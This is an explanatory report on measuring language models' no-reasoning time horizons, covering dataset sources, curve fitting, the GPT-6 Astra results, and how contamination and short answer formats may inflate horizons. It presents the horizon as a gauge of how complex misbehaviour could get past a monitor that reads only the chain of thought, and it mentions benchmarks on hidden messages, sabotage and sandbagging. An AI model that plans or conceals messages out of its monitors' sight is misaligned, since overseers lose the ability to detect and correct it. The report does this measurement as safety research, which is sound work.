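# Problem sources, contamination and answer formats in datasets for no-reasoning time horizons

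## What a no-reasoning horizon is and how its dataset is built

A no-reasoning horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to solve it, that a language model gets right half the time when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. A model with a four-minute horizon has an even chance of correctly answering a problem that takes a person four minutes. Researchers also call this the no-CoT time horizon, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

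Current models write a great deal of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released in September 2026, explains that the company trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they reply, and that in the process they learn to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. In an answer-only test, the model must answer immediately, with no written reasoning.

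People can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, which the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents as a unique opportunity for overseeing AI systems. But anything the model works out without writing does not appear there. Safety researchers measure the horizon because a longer one means that more complex misbehaviour could get past a monitor that reads only the chain of thought.

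The method comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which credits the idea of expressing AI capabilities in human time to an earlier proposal by Richard Ngo. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West et al. (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and reported the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The models worked as agents, using tools over many steps, and the best, OpenAI's o3, reached about 110 minutes. The no-reasoning version uses the same calculation but changes both the tasks and the test condition, so its figures should not be compared with those for agents.

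### From a pile of problems to a number of minutes

Building the dataset starts with choosing problems, and the definition of the horizon depends on that choice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, state the definition for METR's case. Suppose that tasks come from some distribution, and let p(t) be the model's average success rate on tasks from that distribution that take a human time t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, it equals one half at exactly one t, and that t is the horizon. A different distribution of tasks gives a different p(t), and so a different horizon for the same model.

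Each problem then needs a human solving time. At METR, Kwa and colleagues had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that solutions in 2 and 8 minutes make a 4-minute task. They excluded failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in a later version of the suite had no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Solving times also depend heavily on who is timed, so "human minutes" always means the minutes of a particular group. In a side experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code.

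The next step is to collect the model's answers. The main suite of no-reasoning tasks comes from a 2026 paper, *Think Fast*. The same team ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described the run in a post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which the account of the suite below follows. The system prompt put Astra in what it called immediate-recall mode and forbade planning, checking and scratch work. It ended with "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop" (a token is the small chunk of text that a model produces at each step). OpenAI has no current plans to let users switch Astra's reasoning off, and the team ran the model at low reasoning effort. They took one answer per question from Astra, but had taken eight from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, under a different prompt and with reasoning set to none. They doubt that these differences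 matter much.

All the horizons discussed from here on rest on the assumption that the models wrote no hidden reasoning. The team counted zero hidden reasoning tokens for Astra, which is decent evidence, but outsiders can see only part of how the model works. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the company deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs. If the count missed some reasoning, the horizon would describe a model that reasons briefly.

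Even when a model writes no reasoning, the amount of computation that goes into its answer can vary. The team also tested adding filler, a meaningless run of counting numbers placed after the question. With 500 numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%. The headline figures use no filler, so they describe only one version of answer-only testing.

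Short-answer tasks are simple to grade because the answer is one number, letter or word, which the grader compares with a key. Generation tasks require longer output, such as a program or an open-ended reply, and need a more elaborate grader. A chance correction then rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero and perfect performance scores one. For tasks in which the model has to detect sabotage, the score is instead the share of bad cases it catches when the threshold allows 1.5% false alarms.

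The last step fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The curve is a logistic one:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(b(ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the human solving time, p(t) the predicted chance of success, h the horizon and b the steepness. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so fitting the formula gives the horizon directly. Kwa and colleagues use the same formula with different notation.

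The formula implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t) raised to the power b. For example, if a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems, its odds are 4 and 1/4. The odds fall sixteenfold when the time rises sixteenfold, so b is 1. The odds at one minute then equal h in minutes, so the horizon is 4 minutes. For an eight-minute problem, the curve predicts odds of 1/2, or a success rate of one in three.

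If a flaw in the dataset multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 at every length, 50% success at the midpoint becomes 60%, and the horizon rises from 4 minutes to 6 even though the model is no more able. The horizon changes more on a flatter curve, because it is multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/b, where b is the steepness. The fit behind the team's rough figure for Astra has a steepness of 0.554, so the same flaw would double the horizon. That fit puts 80% success at 1.5 minutes and 50% at 18.7 minutes, and by the formula success would fall to 20% only at about 3.8 hours. Modest errors in accuracy can therefore cause large errors in the horizon, which is the main reason the choice of problems matters.

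When fitting the curve, the team gives every benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) equal weight, whatever its size. A single question in a 36-question benchmark therefore counts for about 146 times as much as one in a 5,250-question benchmark. To estimate uncertainty, they use a bootstrap, which means they resample the data 10,000 times, refit the curve each time, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The resampling also includes uncertainty in the human times.

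The logistic curve also assumes that difficulty for the model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's software tasks and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On those tasks, moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This result concerns agents doing software work and may not hold for answer-only puzzles and mathematics. Still, no-reasoning horizons have just crossed almost exactly the 3-to-30-minute range, and it would be rash to treat equal multiples of the horizon as equal gains without running the same check on these tasks.

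### The suite of September 2026

The team ran Astra on 31 public short-answer benchmarks and 6 public generation benchmarks. The table groups them as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does. It also shows the number of questions Astra answered in each group and, as a sample, both models' raw scores on one benchmark.

| Area | Short-answer benchmarks | Generation benchmarks | Questions | Sample benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
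|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 7 | 0 | 7,331 | Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract reasoning | 5 | 0 | 11,324 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Puzzles | 6 | 0 | 3,483 | Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Language and strategy | 2 | 2 | 1,149 | Lingoly | 31% | 52% |
| Software and cybersecurity | 4 | 2 | 2,757 | Test-case prediction | 54% | 98% |
| Steganography (hidden messages) | 2 | 2 | 2,287 | Encoding | 74% | 75% |
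| Sabotage and monitoring | 5 | 0 | 873 | Sandbagging detection | 18% | 73% |

Competition mathematics contributes 897 problems. Under equal weighting, it supplies one thirty-first of the short-answer fit, about 3%, so the pooled horizon is not mainly a mathematics result. Mathematics still has more influence than that share suggests, because a second group has also measured a no-reasoning horizon on it.

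The mixture of tasks is strange for measuring how long a model can think without writing out its reasoning. It combines school exam questions and Sudoku grids with tests of whether the model can spot a sabotaged training run, and human time means something different in each. A person spends minutes filling in a Sudoku grid by elimination, but may spend much of the time on an exam question recalling a fact. The team's own complaint is narrower. They would like more variation in human time within each benchmark, and more benchmarks with long tasks.

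### The headline figures

For GPT-5.5, the pooled short-answer horizon is 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. (The post lists 32 benchmarks for this figure in one table and 31 in another.) For GPT-6 Astra, the team estimates a horizon of roughly 8 minutes to 1 hour and thinks 15 to 40 minutes is most likely. That range depends on ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks, each scored at zero. The team added them because Astra had saturated ten of the real benchmarks, scoring at least 98% on each, so those benchmarks no longer showed where the model fails.

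The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made its own measurement using only competition mathematics. Its results, given in the external-evaluation section of the system card, are 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. The institute warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. On the suite's own 897 competition problems, Astra's horizon has a median of 24.3 minutes, with an interval of 17.1 to 41.2, which agrees well with the institute's number. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but much less so about the problems, since both sets could share the same defect.

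The finding that Astra can do more than earlier models without written reasoning is about as well established as anything in this area, but its horizon in minutes is much less certain. The interval for GPT-5.5 is wide enough to contain the whole range proposed for Astra, so the pooled intervals alone can't distinguish the two models. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in METR's horizons move together across models, since a batch of unusually easy tasks raises the horizon of every model that attempts it. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than single values. The raw scores also support a difference, as Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average across all of them. OpenAI likewise found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, including tasks that demand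 an immediate numeric answer.

However, people usually quote and extrapolate the horizon in minutes. The suite's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that no-reasoning horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, with an estimate of 30 minutes for the end of the decade. If the figures for Astra are right, horizons passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may already have passed 30. Judging whether those figures are credible requires knowing what went into the dataset.

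Three choices about the dataset matter most. First, many of the problems come from public sources, including competitions, so a model may have seen a test problem or a near copy of it in training (item contamination), or may have trained heavily on problems of the same type without seeing the test problems (task familiarity). Second, most of the tasks ask for a single number, letter or word, which a model can sometimes get right without solving the problem. The guess rate is how often this happens. Third, the suite mostly leaves out tasks that a grader could judge only by reading an explanation.

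## Why problems come from public competitions and how they reach training data

A hard problem with one definite answer takes an expert a long time to write. Contest organizers have been writing such problems for decades, so old contests are a natural source for anyone who needs hundreds of them for a test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* doesn't name the contests behind the suite's 897 competition problems. Two well-known sources of competition problems in general are the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high-school students, and MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from the AIME and similar contests.

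### What makes competition problems convenient

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME. Students have three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which is easy to grade and suits answer-only testing. The supply of problems is also large, because the MAA has held the exam since 1983 and in recent years has set two versions, with different questions of equal difficulty according to MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II*.

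*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) made automatic grading work for fractions and formulas as well. Every problem in MATH has a worked solution with the final answer in a box. The answers follow fixed formatting rules (for example, polynomials are written from the highest power down), and the grader treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal.

Official contests also have reliable wording and answer keys, because the organizers check both before the exam. Problems from less formal sources are less reliable. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, built a test set automatically from posts on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a large online forum for contest mathematics. Ten graduate students checked a tenth of it and marked 88% of the answers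 as correct, 8% as wrong and 4% as having no definite answer. A model that solved every problem would still lose points on the flawed ones, so its measured horizon would be too short.

A horizon dataset needs a wide range of difficulty because the curve has to cover both problems the model solves and problems it fails. MATH grades each problem from 1 to 5. The opening problems of a middle-school contest are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. *Competition-MATH*, part of EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, lists 437 problems at level 1 and 1,324 at level 5 among the 5,000 test problems. These levels only rank problems by difficulty, so someone still has to convert them into minutes.

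Contests help with that conversion because it is clear who the solvers are. The MAA has invited at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to take the AIME. But a time limit doesn't directly show how long a person needs for each problem, and the same exam can suggest quite different times. A student who solves all 15 AIME problems in the three hours allowed averages at most 12 minutes on each. Most students solve far fewer. *What is the AIME?* (Cheng, 2026), a guide from a test-preparation company, describes scores of 5 to 7 as a sign of strong ability. A student with six correct answers has used 30 minutes of exam time for each one.

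Hendrycks and colleagues' small human test on MATH shows the same problem. They gave six university students one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, losing points only to arithmetic slips. An hour for 20 problems is an average of three minutes each, so most were short tasks for the medallist. The other student didn't solve 12 of them, so those problems have no solving time for that student.

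### How the problems reach training data

In 2021, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH right, and they did better when they answered immediately than when they first wrote out the steps. Astra's answer-only score on the suite's competition problems is 77%. The two sets of problems differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is very large. Contest problems became standard training material over the same years, so part of the rise may come from practice on similar problems or from having seen the test problems.

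Contest problems reach training data most simply through public web pages. Cheng points students to the AoPS wiki for every past AIME problem with worked solutions, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the contest problems in MATH are available on the AoPS site. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) collected 6,469 contest problems and 14,223 solutions from AoPS, more than two solutions per problem. Problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME typically had the most. A broad collection of web text used for training could easily include one of these problems several times, each time with the answer nearby.

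Taking a dataset down from one site does little to limit access once copies have spread to others. A copyright takedown notice has blocked access to MATH through its page on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets (*Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*). But EvalScope offers the same problems under another name, and its sample record for a test problem includes both the answer and the full worked solution.

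Researchers also turn forums into training sets on purpose. Mahdavi and colleagues started with 1,076,712 AoPS discussions. One language model picked out the 478,337 that contained a mathematical question, a second extracted the questions and answers, and a third rewrote the answers as step-by-step solutions. The result was AoPS-Instruct, a training set of about 666,000 question-answer pairs by the paper's headline count. (A more detailed count gives 647,255 pairs from posts before January 2024.)

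Mahdavi and colleagues found that 72.7% of the MATH training problems also appeared word for word in their forum data. The MATH test problems come from the same contests, so the raw forum data probably contains a large share of them too. To keep test problems out of AoPS-Instruct, the team removed any question-answer pair that shared ten consecutive words with a common benchmark. They acknowledge that such filters miss rephrased questions.

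For example, in one MATH problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7: one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. If a language model rewrites the problem so that Ana picks two beads from a box, a ten-word filter may find no match, even though the reasoning and the answer are the same.

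Developers have good reason to use such rewriting. AoPS-Instruct applied it to the solutions, which forum users tend to write very briefly. On an early version of the dataset, training on the original solutions gave 39.1% on MATH, while training on versions rewritten by a stronger model gave 57.5%.

Contest problems also enter training through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best with hard problems that have short, reliable answers, so contest problems suit training for the same reasons they suit benchmarks.

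DAPO-Math-17K is a common training set of this kind, with about 17,000 problems. According to *Re²* (2026), the problems come from AoPS and official competition sources, and every answer was converted to an integer to make automatic grading reliable. *Prune as You Generate* (2026) adds that the problems were changed to require an integer. For example, a problem whose answer was 3/7 could instead ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 10. A search of the training data for the original question and answer would then miss it.

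The set is still in use. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (October 2026) used it for training and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams for testing. *ReDiPPO* (2026) combined it with 40,188 more problems that have integer answers, then dropped every problem that the model got right on all eight attempts, so the training concentrated on problems the model couldn't yet solve reliably.

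These papers describe common research practice, so they can't show which problems Astra saw. But they make it unlikely that a leading model has seen little contest mathematics. The concern extends beyond mathematics, because the suite includes 462 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and 3,951 questions from A-levels, the British school-leaving exams.

### Seeing the problem and practising the type

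In item contamination, the training data include the marble problem or the version about beads, and the model can give the answer 7 from memory. In task familiarity, the data include neither version but do include thousands of other problems about choosing from partly identical objects. The model can learn from these to count the matching pairs and the mixed pairs separately. It will then get the marble problem right in any wording, and also when the numbers change.

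In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction using a thought experiment. A model that has seen only 3 school mathematics questions may still have to reason through several steps to answer a fourth. After 10,000, it may only need to complete a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides an example of familiarity. The researchers trained a model on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 contest problems, and tested it on 121 AMC problems from 2023 to 2025 and 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. None of the test problems were in DeepScaleR, so the reinforcement learning involved no item contamination, though the underlying model's earlier training data may have included some of the older problems. The reinforcement learning still gave the model a great deal of practice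 on the same kind of problem.

Removing test problems from the training data can't undo this practice. A filter deletes the training problems that match the test, but the model gains familiarity from all the problems that remain. To prevent that, a developer would have to delete all contest mathematics, which would also remove the ability the training was supposed to produce.

New test problems don't remove familiarity either if they follow the old format. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes 45 problems that students in an olympiad training programme wrote to imitate the AIME. Each exam has 15 problems, lasts three hours and asks for integers from 0 to 999. Practice on past AIME exams would therefore help a model solve the new problems.

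Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how large the effect can be. They trained four small models on AoPS-Instruct, which stops at the end of 2023, and tested them on problems posted to the forum in 2024. All four improved. One rose from 11.7% to 20.1%, which nearly doubles its odds of a correct answer. If the odds of a correct answer-only response rose by the same factor at every task length, a horizon fitted with a steepness of 1 would nearly double too.

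This comparison has limits. The models wrote out their solutions, so the gain could be larger or smaller when they have to answer at once. Some of the 2024 posts may also be reworded old problems, in which case item contamination explains part of the improvement. The benefit also didn't appear on every test. The same model solved one of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 before the extra training and none afterwards.

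In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small model on more than 5 million school-level and computer-generated exercises. It then did about as well on MATH as a model 130 times larger that hadn't trained on them. Both scored only between 5% and 6%, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems.

Whether familiarity makes a horizon misleading depends on what people use the horizon for. It is a reasonable measure of ability at contest problems, because a well-practised model can solve new ones without writing anything down, and human contestants practise on past exams too. But safety researchers care about silent planning and concealment, which the model may have practised far less. If so, a 20-minute horizon on contest mathematics is weak evidence that the model could do 20 minutes' worth of silent planning.

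### What a competition set over-represents

A contest problem has to contain everything the solver needs and lead to a neat answer that a student can reach under exam conditions. Students never have to work out what the question should be, look for missing information or decide when an answer is good enough. The AIME also covers only a narrow range of mathematics. According to *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*, a guide for students in Washington state, every problem can be solved with methods taught before calculus, and students can't use calculators.

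Many contest problems also depend on a trick. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people can't solve most of the problems in MATH by directly applying standard school methods, and often rely on problem-solving techniques and rules of thumb instead. They add that a model can learn many of these from the dataset's 7,500 training problems.

One forum problem that Mahdavi and colleagues reproduce asks for the whole-number solutions of an equation that requires 2^(2^x) + 1 to be a multiple of 17. The numbers grow so fast that testing values of x one by one soon becomes impractical, so the solution uses remainders. When you divide powers of 2 by 17, the remainders repeat every eight steps. From x = 3 onwards, the exponent 2^x is a multiple of 8, so 2^(2^x) leaves a remainder of 1 and 2^(2^x) + 1 leaves a remainder of 2. That rules out every x above 2, and checking 0, 1 and 2 leaves only x = 2.

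Someone who doesn't know the trick might spend twenty minutes looking for it, while someone who does could finish in one minute. The human time in a horizon dataset includes that search. A model that has learned to recognize this type of problem can skip the search, but its success still counts as solving a twenty-minute problem. The model could also find x = 2 by trying three values, without showing that no other solution exists, and it would get full marks if only the final answer were graded.

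The need for a neat answer also excludes much of contest mathematics. Proof questions are the largest category in Mahdavi and colleagues' forum data, at 32%, ahead of numerical questions at 28.7%. Their test set leaves out proof questions because they have no single answer to check.

This removes many of the longest problems in particular. In 2026 the MAA invited about 600 of the top AIME scorers to its two national olympiads, each with six proof problems over nine hours, or 90 minutes per problem, compared with 12 on the AIME. Because American contests switch to proofs when the problems become long, it is harder to find the tasks the suite lacks, which take a long time to solve but have short answers. *CrowdMath* (2026), which introduces a dataset of discussions about open research problems, describes competition-style sets as well suited to problems with known solutions but less representative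 of complex open ones.

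## How memorized problems raise answer-only scores, and how recall is detected

Item contamination can raise scores in any kind of test, but it probably matters more when the model can't write out its reasoning.

### Why memory helps more in answer-only tests

Recalled answers can raise scores more in an answer-only test than in one that allows written reasoning. If a model solves 95% of a set of contest problems with written reasoning, recall can add at most 5 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored only 39% on the suite's competition problems when it had to answer immediately, so recall could add far more to its answer-only score.

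Recall also takes little computation. A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. When the model writes out its reasoning, each pass can build on the results of earlier ones, so it can carry out long chains of steps. In an answer-only test, it has to fit all the steps into one pass, or a few if the answer is several tokens long. That rules out many long calculations, but a model that has memorized the answer only has to look it up.

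Long problems can be as easy to recall as short ones. An AIME answer has at most three digits, whether the problem takes a student 2 minutes or 40. Suppose a model solves 80% of short problems and 20% of long ones without recall. If it remembers one answer in five at every length and solves the other problems at its usual rate, its scores rise to 84% and 36%. Recall therefore helps most with the longest problems, which lengthens the horizon.

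Short answers are also easier to recall than long solutions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed near that of models that had seen none, but at about 100 copies it jumped. Long solutions were harder to recall, especially when tokens were sampled more randomly. In the largest model, trained with 316 copies, this randomness cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Errors build up over a long text, so a model with a 99% chance of getting each token right would reproduce a 400-token solution only 2% of the time, while a three-digit answer has far fewer tokens to get wrong.

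However, these models could recite a solution until they reached the answer, whereas an answer-only test requires the answer first. A model that has seen the answer only at the end of a page of working may be unable to give it immediately. Answer keys and question-answer datasets remove this obstacle because they put the answer next to the question. How often large models can recall an answer without first reciting the working is an open question, and recall may be less of a problem than the other arguments suggest.

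Finally, an answer-only reply leaves no working to inspect. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested models on 272 university-level proof problems and used an AI research tool to look for solutions online. None of five models did significantly better on the problems whose solutions it found online. The paper attributes this partly to the grading rules, which penalize proofs that join remembered fragments without a complete argument.

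Web searches miss a lot of exposure, which weakens that evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On its science and mathematics questions, tests of the models revealed about 38 percentage points more memorization than web searches did. Some of the proof problems without online solutions may therefore have been in the training data too. Still, a grader can check whether the argument in a proof holds together, which is impossible when the response is only a number such as 7.

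### Stored answers, stored methods and partial recall

A model can remember the answer itself, a method that produces it, or something that merely narrows down the possibilities.

Recalling a memorized answer may depend on the exact wording of the question. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which adding reworded MMLU questions to the training data of Meta's Llama 2 raised its MMLU score from 45–55% to nearly 89%.

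Another example from He and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a stored answer from a stored method. They asked a model for the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself, and it correctly answered 72 degrees. When they reduced the question to a few keywords, it gave the same answer with an explanation, and they take this as a sign of direct recall. But the model also answered 60 degrees for a hexagon and 80 degrees for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. Dividing 360 by the number of sides gives all three answers, so the model may have learned that rule and applied it too readily.

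An experiment with altered arithmetic has a similar problem. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) took word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and redefined plus, minus, times and divide in the prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave the correct answer under the new definitions 0.2% of the time and the answer to the original problem 42.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that it had memorized the original answers, but it could also have reached them by ignoring the new definitions and doing ordinary arithmetic.

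Partial recall is harder still to identify. If a model recalls only that the answer to an AIME problem is a multiple of 100, ten of the thousand possible answers remain, so a random guess among them succeeds one time in ten. On MMLU, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that five of six models could recall both the question wording and the answer options exactly or almost exactly. Recalling the options could help a model rule some out even if it can't recall which one is correct.

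A model may also combine memory with calculation on the same problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorization can coexist with genuine reasoning, which makes the two hard to distinguish by final answers alone. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to look for recall.

### How partial-prompt completion works

A widely used test checks whether a model can finish a problem after seeing only the beginning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used it on Qwen2.5, an earlier family of models from Alibaba. They gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem as plain text, without the markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends, so the model was free to continue the problem like any other text. The model always chose the most probable next token, so its output did not depend on chance.

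The researchers then compared the continuation with the missing text. Exact match counts a continuation only if it reproduces the missing text exactly. ROUGE-L is looser and gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

One of their examples gives the model only the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power. It then gave the right answer, 7, since n can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, wrote a different question about divisors. Nothing in the opening suggests 2^24, so Qwen is very unlikely to have guessed the rest.

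The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after both models.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 40% given | First 60% | First 80% | Llama 3.1-8B, first 40% given | First 60% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
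| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for more than half of the MATH-500 problems, but for none of the newer problems. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in its training data.

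This is much weaker evidence that the model had memorized the answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, but Wu and colleagues let it write as much as it needed. It could restore the question and then solve it, and its replies often contained coherent reasoning. The share it could have answered correctly without writing anything first may be far lower.

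Wu and colleagues ran the test to explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when rewards were random instead of based on correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned. When the researchers repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

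Much of the apparent improvement has a simpler explanation, which the paper also reports: the model was getting used to the format. It did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat markers. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems also differ from MATH in that many of their answers are long decimals. The completion test is therefore better evidence of contamination than the training experiment.

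### False alarms and missed cases

A model can complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is predictable. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens using seven open models and the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. When the models were given the first 80% of the text, exact match flagged 8.6% of cases as memorized. Three of the models could have seen the 2025 problems. The 2026 exam came after all seven models, but exact match still flagged 6.2% of its cases. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after an 80% cut.

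Exact match raised no false alarms on these problems when 40% or 60% of the text was given, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.9%. ROUGE-L is less reliable. With a threshold of 0.75, it flagged 2.1% of cases when 60% of the text was given and 13.1% when 80% was given.

Wu and colleagues' main result holds up well because it used exact match at the 60% cut. The AIME may not be a perfect comparison for MATH-500, because 36% of MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left after the cut, and short endings are easier to predict. But in Anand's study, the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family reproduced only 1.2% to 3.0% of MATH-500 exactly, so predictable endings can't plausibly account for the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found.

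Anand also tried counting a problem as memorized only if models from other families did badly on it. Under the ROUGE-L measure, this cut the figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The figures for the five models from other families fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. The correction removes many predictable endings, but it would also remove any problem that every family has memorized. This is a serious drawback for famous contest problems, which probably appear in most developers' training data.

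The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. At the 60% cut, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly, while the new model reproduced only 2.6%. Anand suggests that the new model may have kept the benefit of contamination while losing the ability to repeat the text, but says the result doesn't prove this. The new model may also have forgotten some of the problems.

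Results from Olmo 3, a model with public training data, gave another reason to doubt the test. Anand couldn't search that data directly, so he used the previous Olmo model's data and another web collection as proxies. At the 60% cut, ROUGE-L flagged 1 of the 28 problems that appeared in the web collection and 16 of the 163 that appeared in neither source. If the test detected exposure, it should have flagged a larger share of the first group. The comparison is approximate because Olmo 3's own data may differ from the proxies.

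### Scores based on the probability of the text

Other tests look at how probable a model finds a text and don't ask it to write anything. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a test of this kind called CoDeC. It measures the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a test problem, then measures it again with another problem from the same dataset placed in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra problem usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model has memorized the dataset, the extra problem adds little and can disrupt the recall. The score is the share of problems that become less probable:

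S = (number of problems with Δ(x) < 0) / N

Here Δ(x) is the log-probability of problem x with the extra problem minus the log-probability without it, and N is the number of problems in the dataset. On models with known training data, the scores almost perfectly separated the datasets that were in training from those that weren't.

Senatorov and colleagues used CoDeC to check four small open models on MATH. The scores were 26.3% for Gemma 2 2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 70.8% for Falcon3 3B. For comparison, Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predate MATH, scored 14.9%.

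They infer that models could solve much of MATH by recall, but the scores don't establish this. A score of 45.9% doesn't mean that a model has memorized 45.9% of the problems. Zawalski and colleagues found that datasets a model has never seen can score as high as 60%, and they treat a score alone as a warning sign only above 80%. Only Falcon3's score is above the range for unseen data. The gap between the four models and Pythia is more informative, but Pythia is an imperfect baseline because its training data predate the MATH dataset but not the contests that supplied the problems. CoDeC also can't show whether a model trained on the problems themselves or on closely related material, because both raise the score.

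Senatorov and colleagues also trained the models to answer without reasoning. Qwen3-4B then solved 43% of its MATH test problems and 49% of those in iGSM, a set of computer-generated problems on which its CoDeC score was 0%. A high answer-only score therefore doesn't show recall by itself, because even a small model can answer many new problems without reasoning after training on the same type.

### Following an answer through the layers

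If recall needs fewer steps than calculation, a recalled answer should form in earlier layers than a calculated one. LogitTrace, a test by He et al., checks for this. They give the model a problem followed by "Answer:" and examine the position where the answer would begin, so the setup is very close to an answer-only test.

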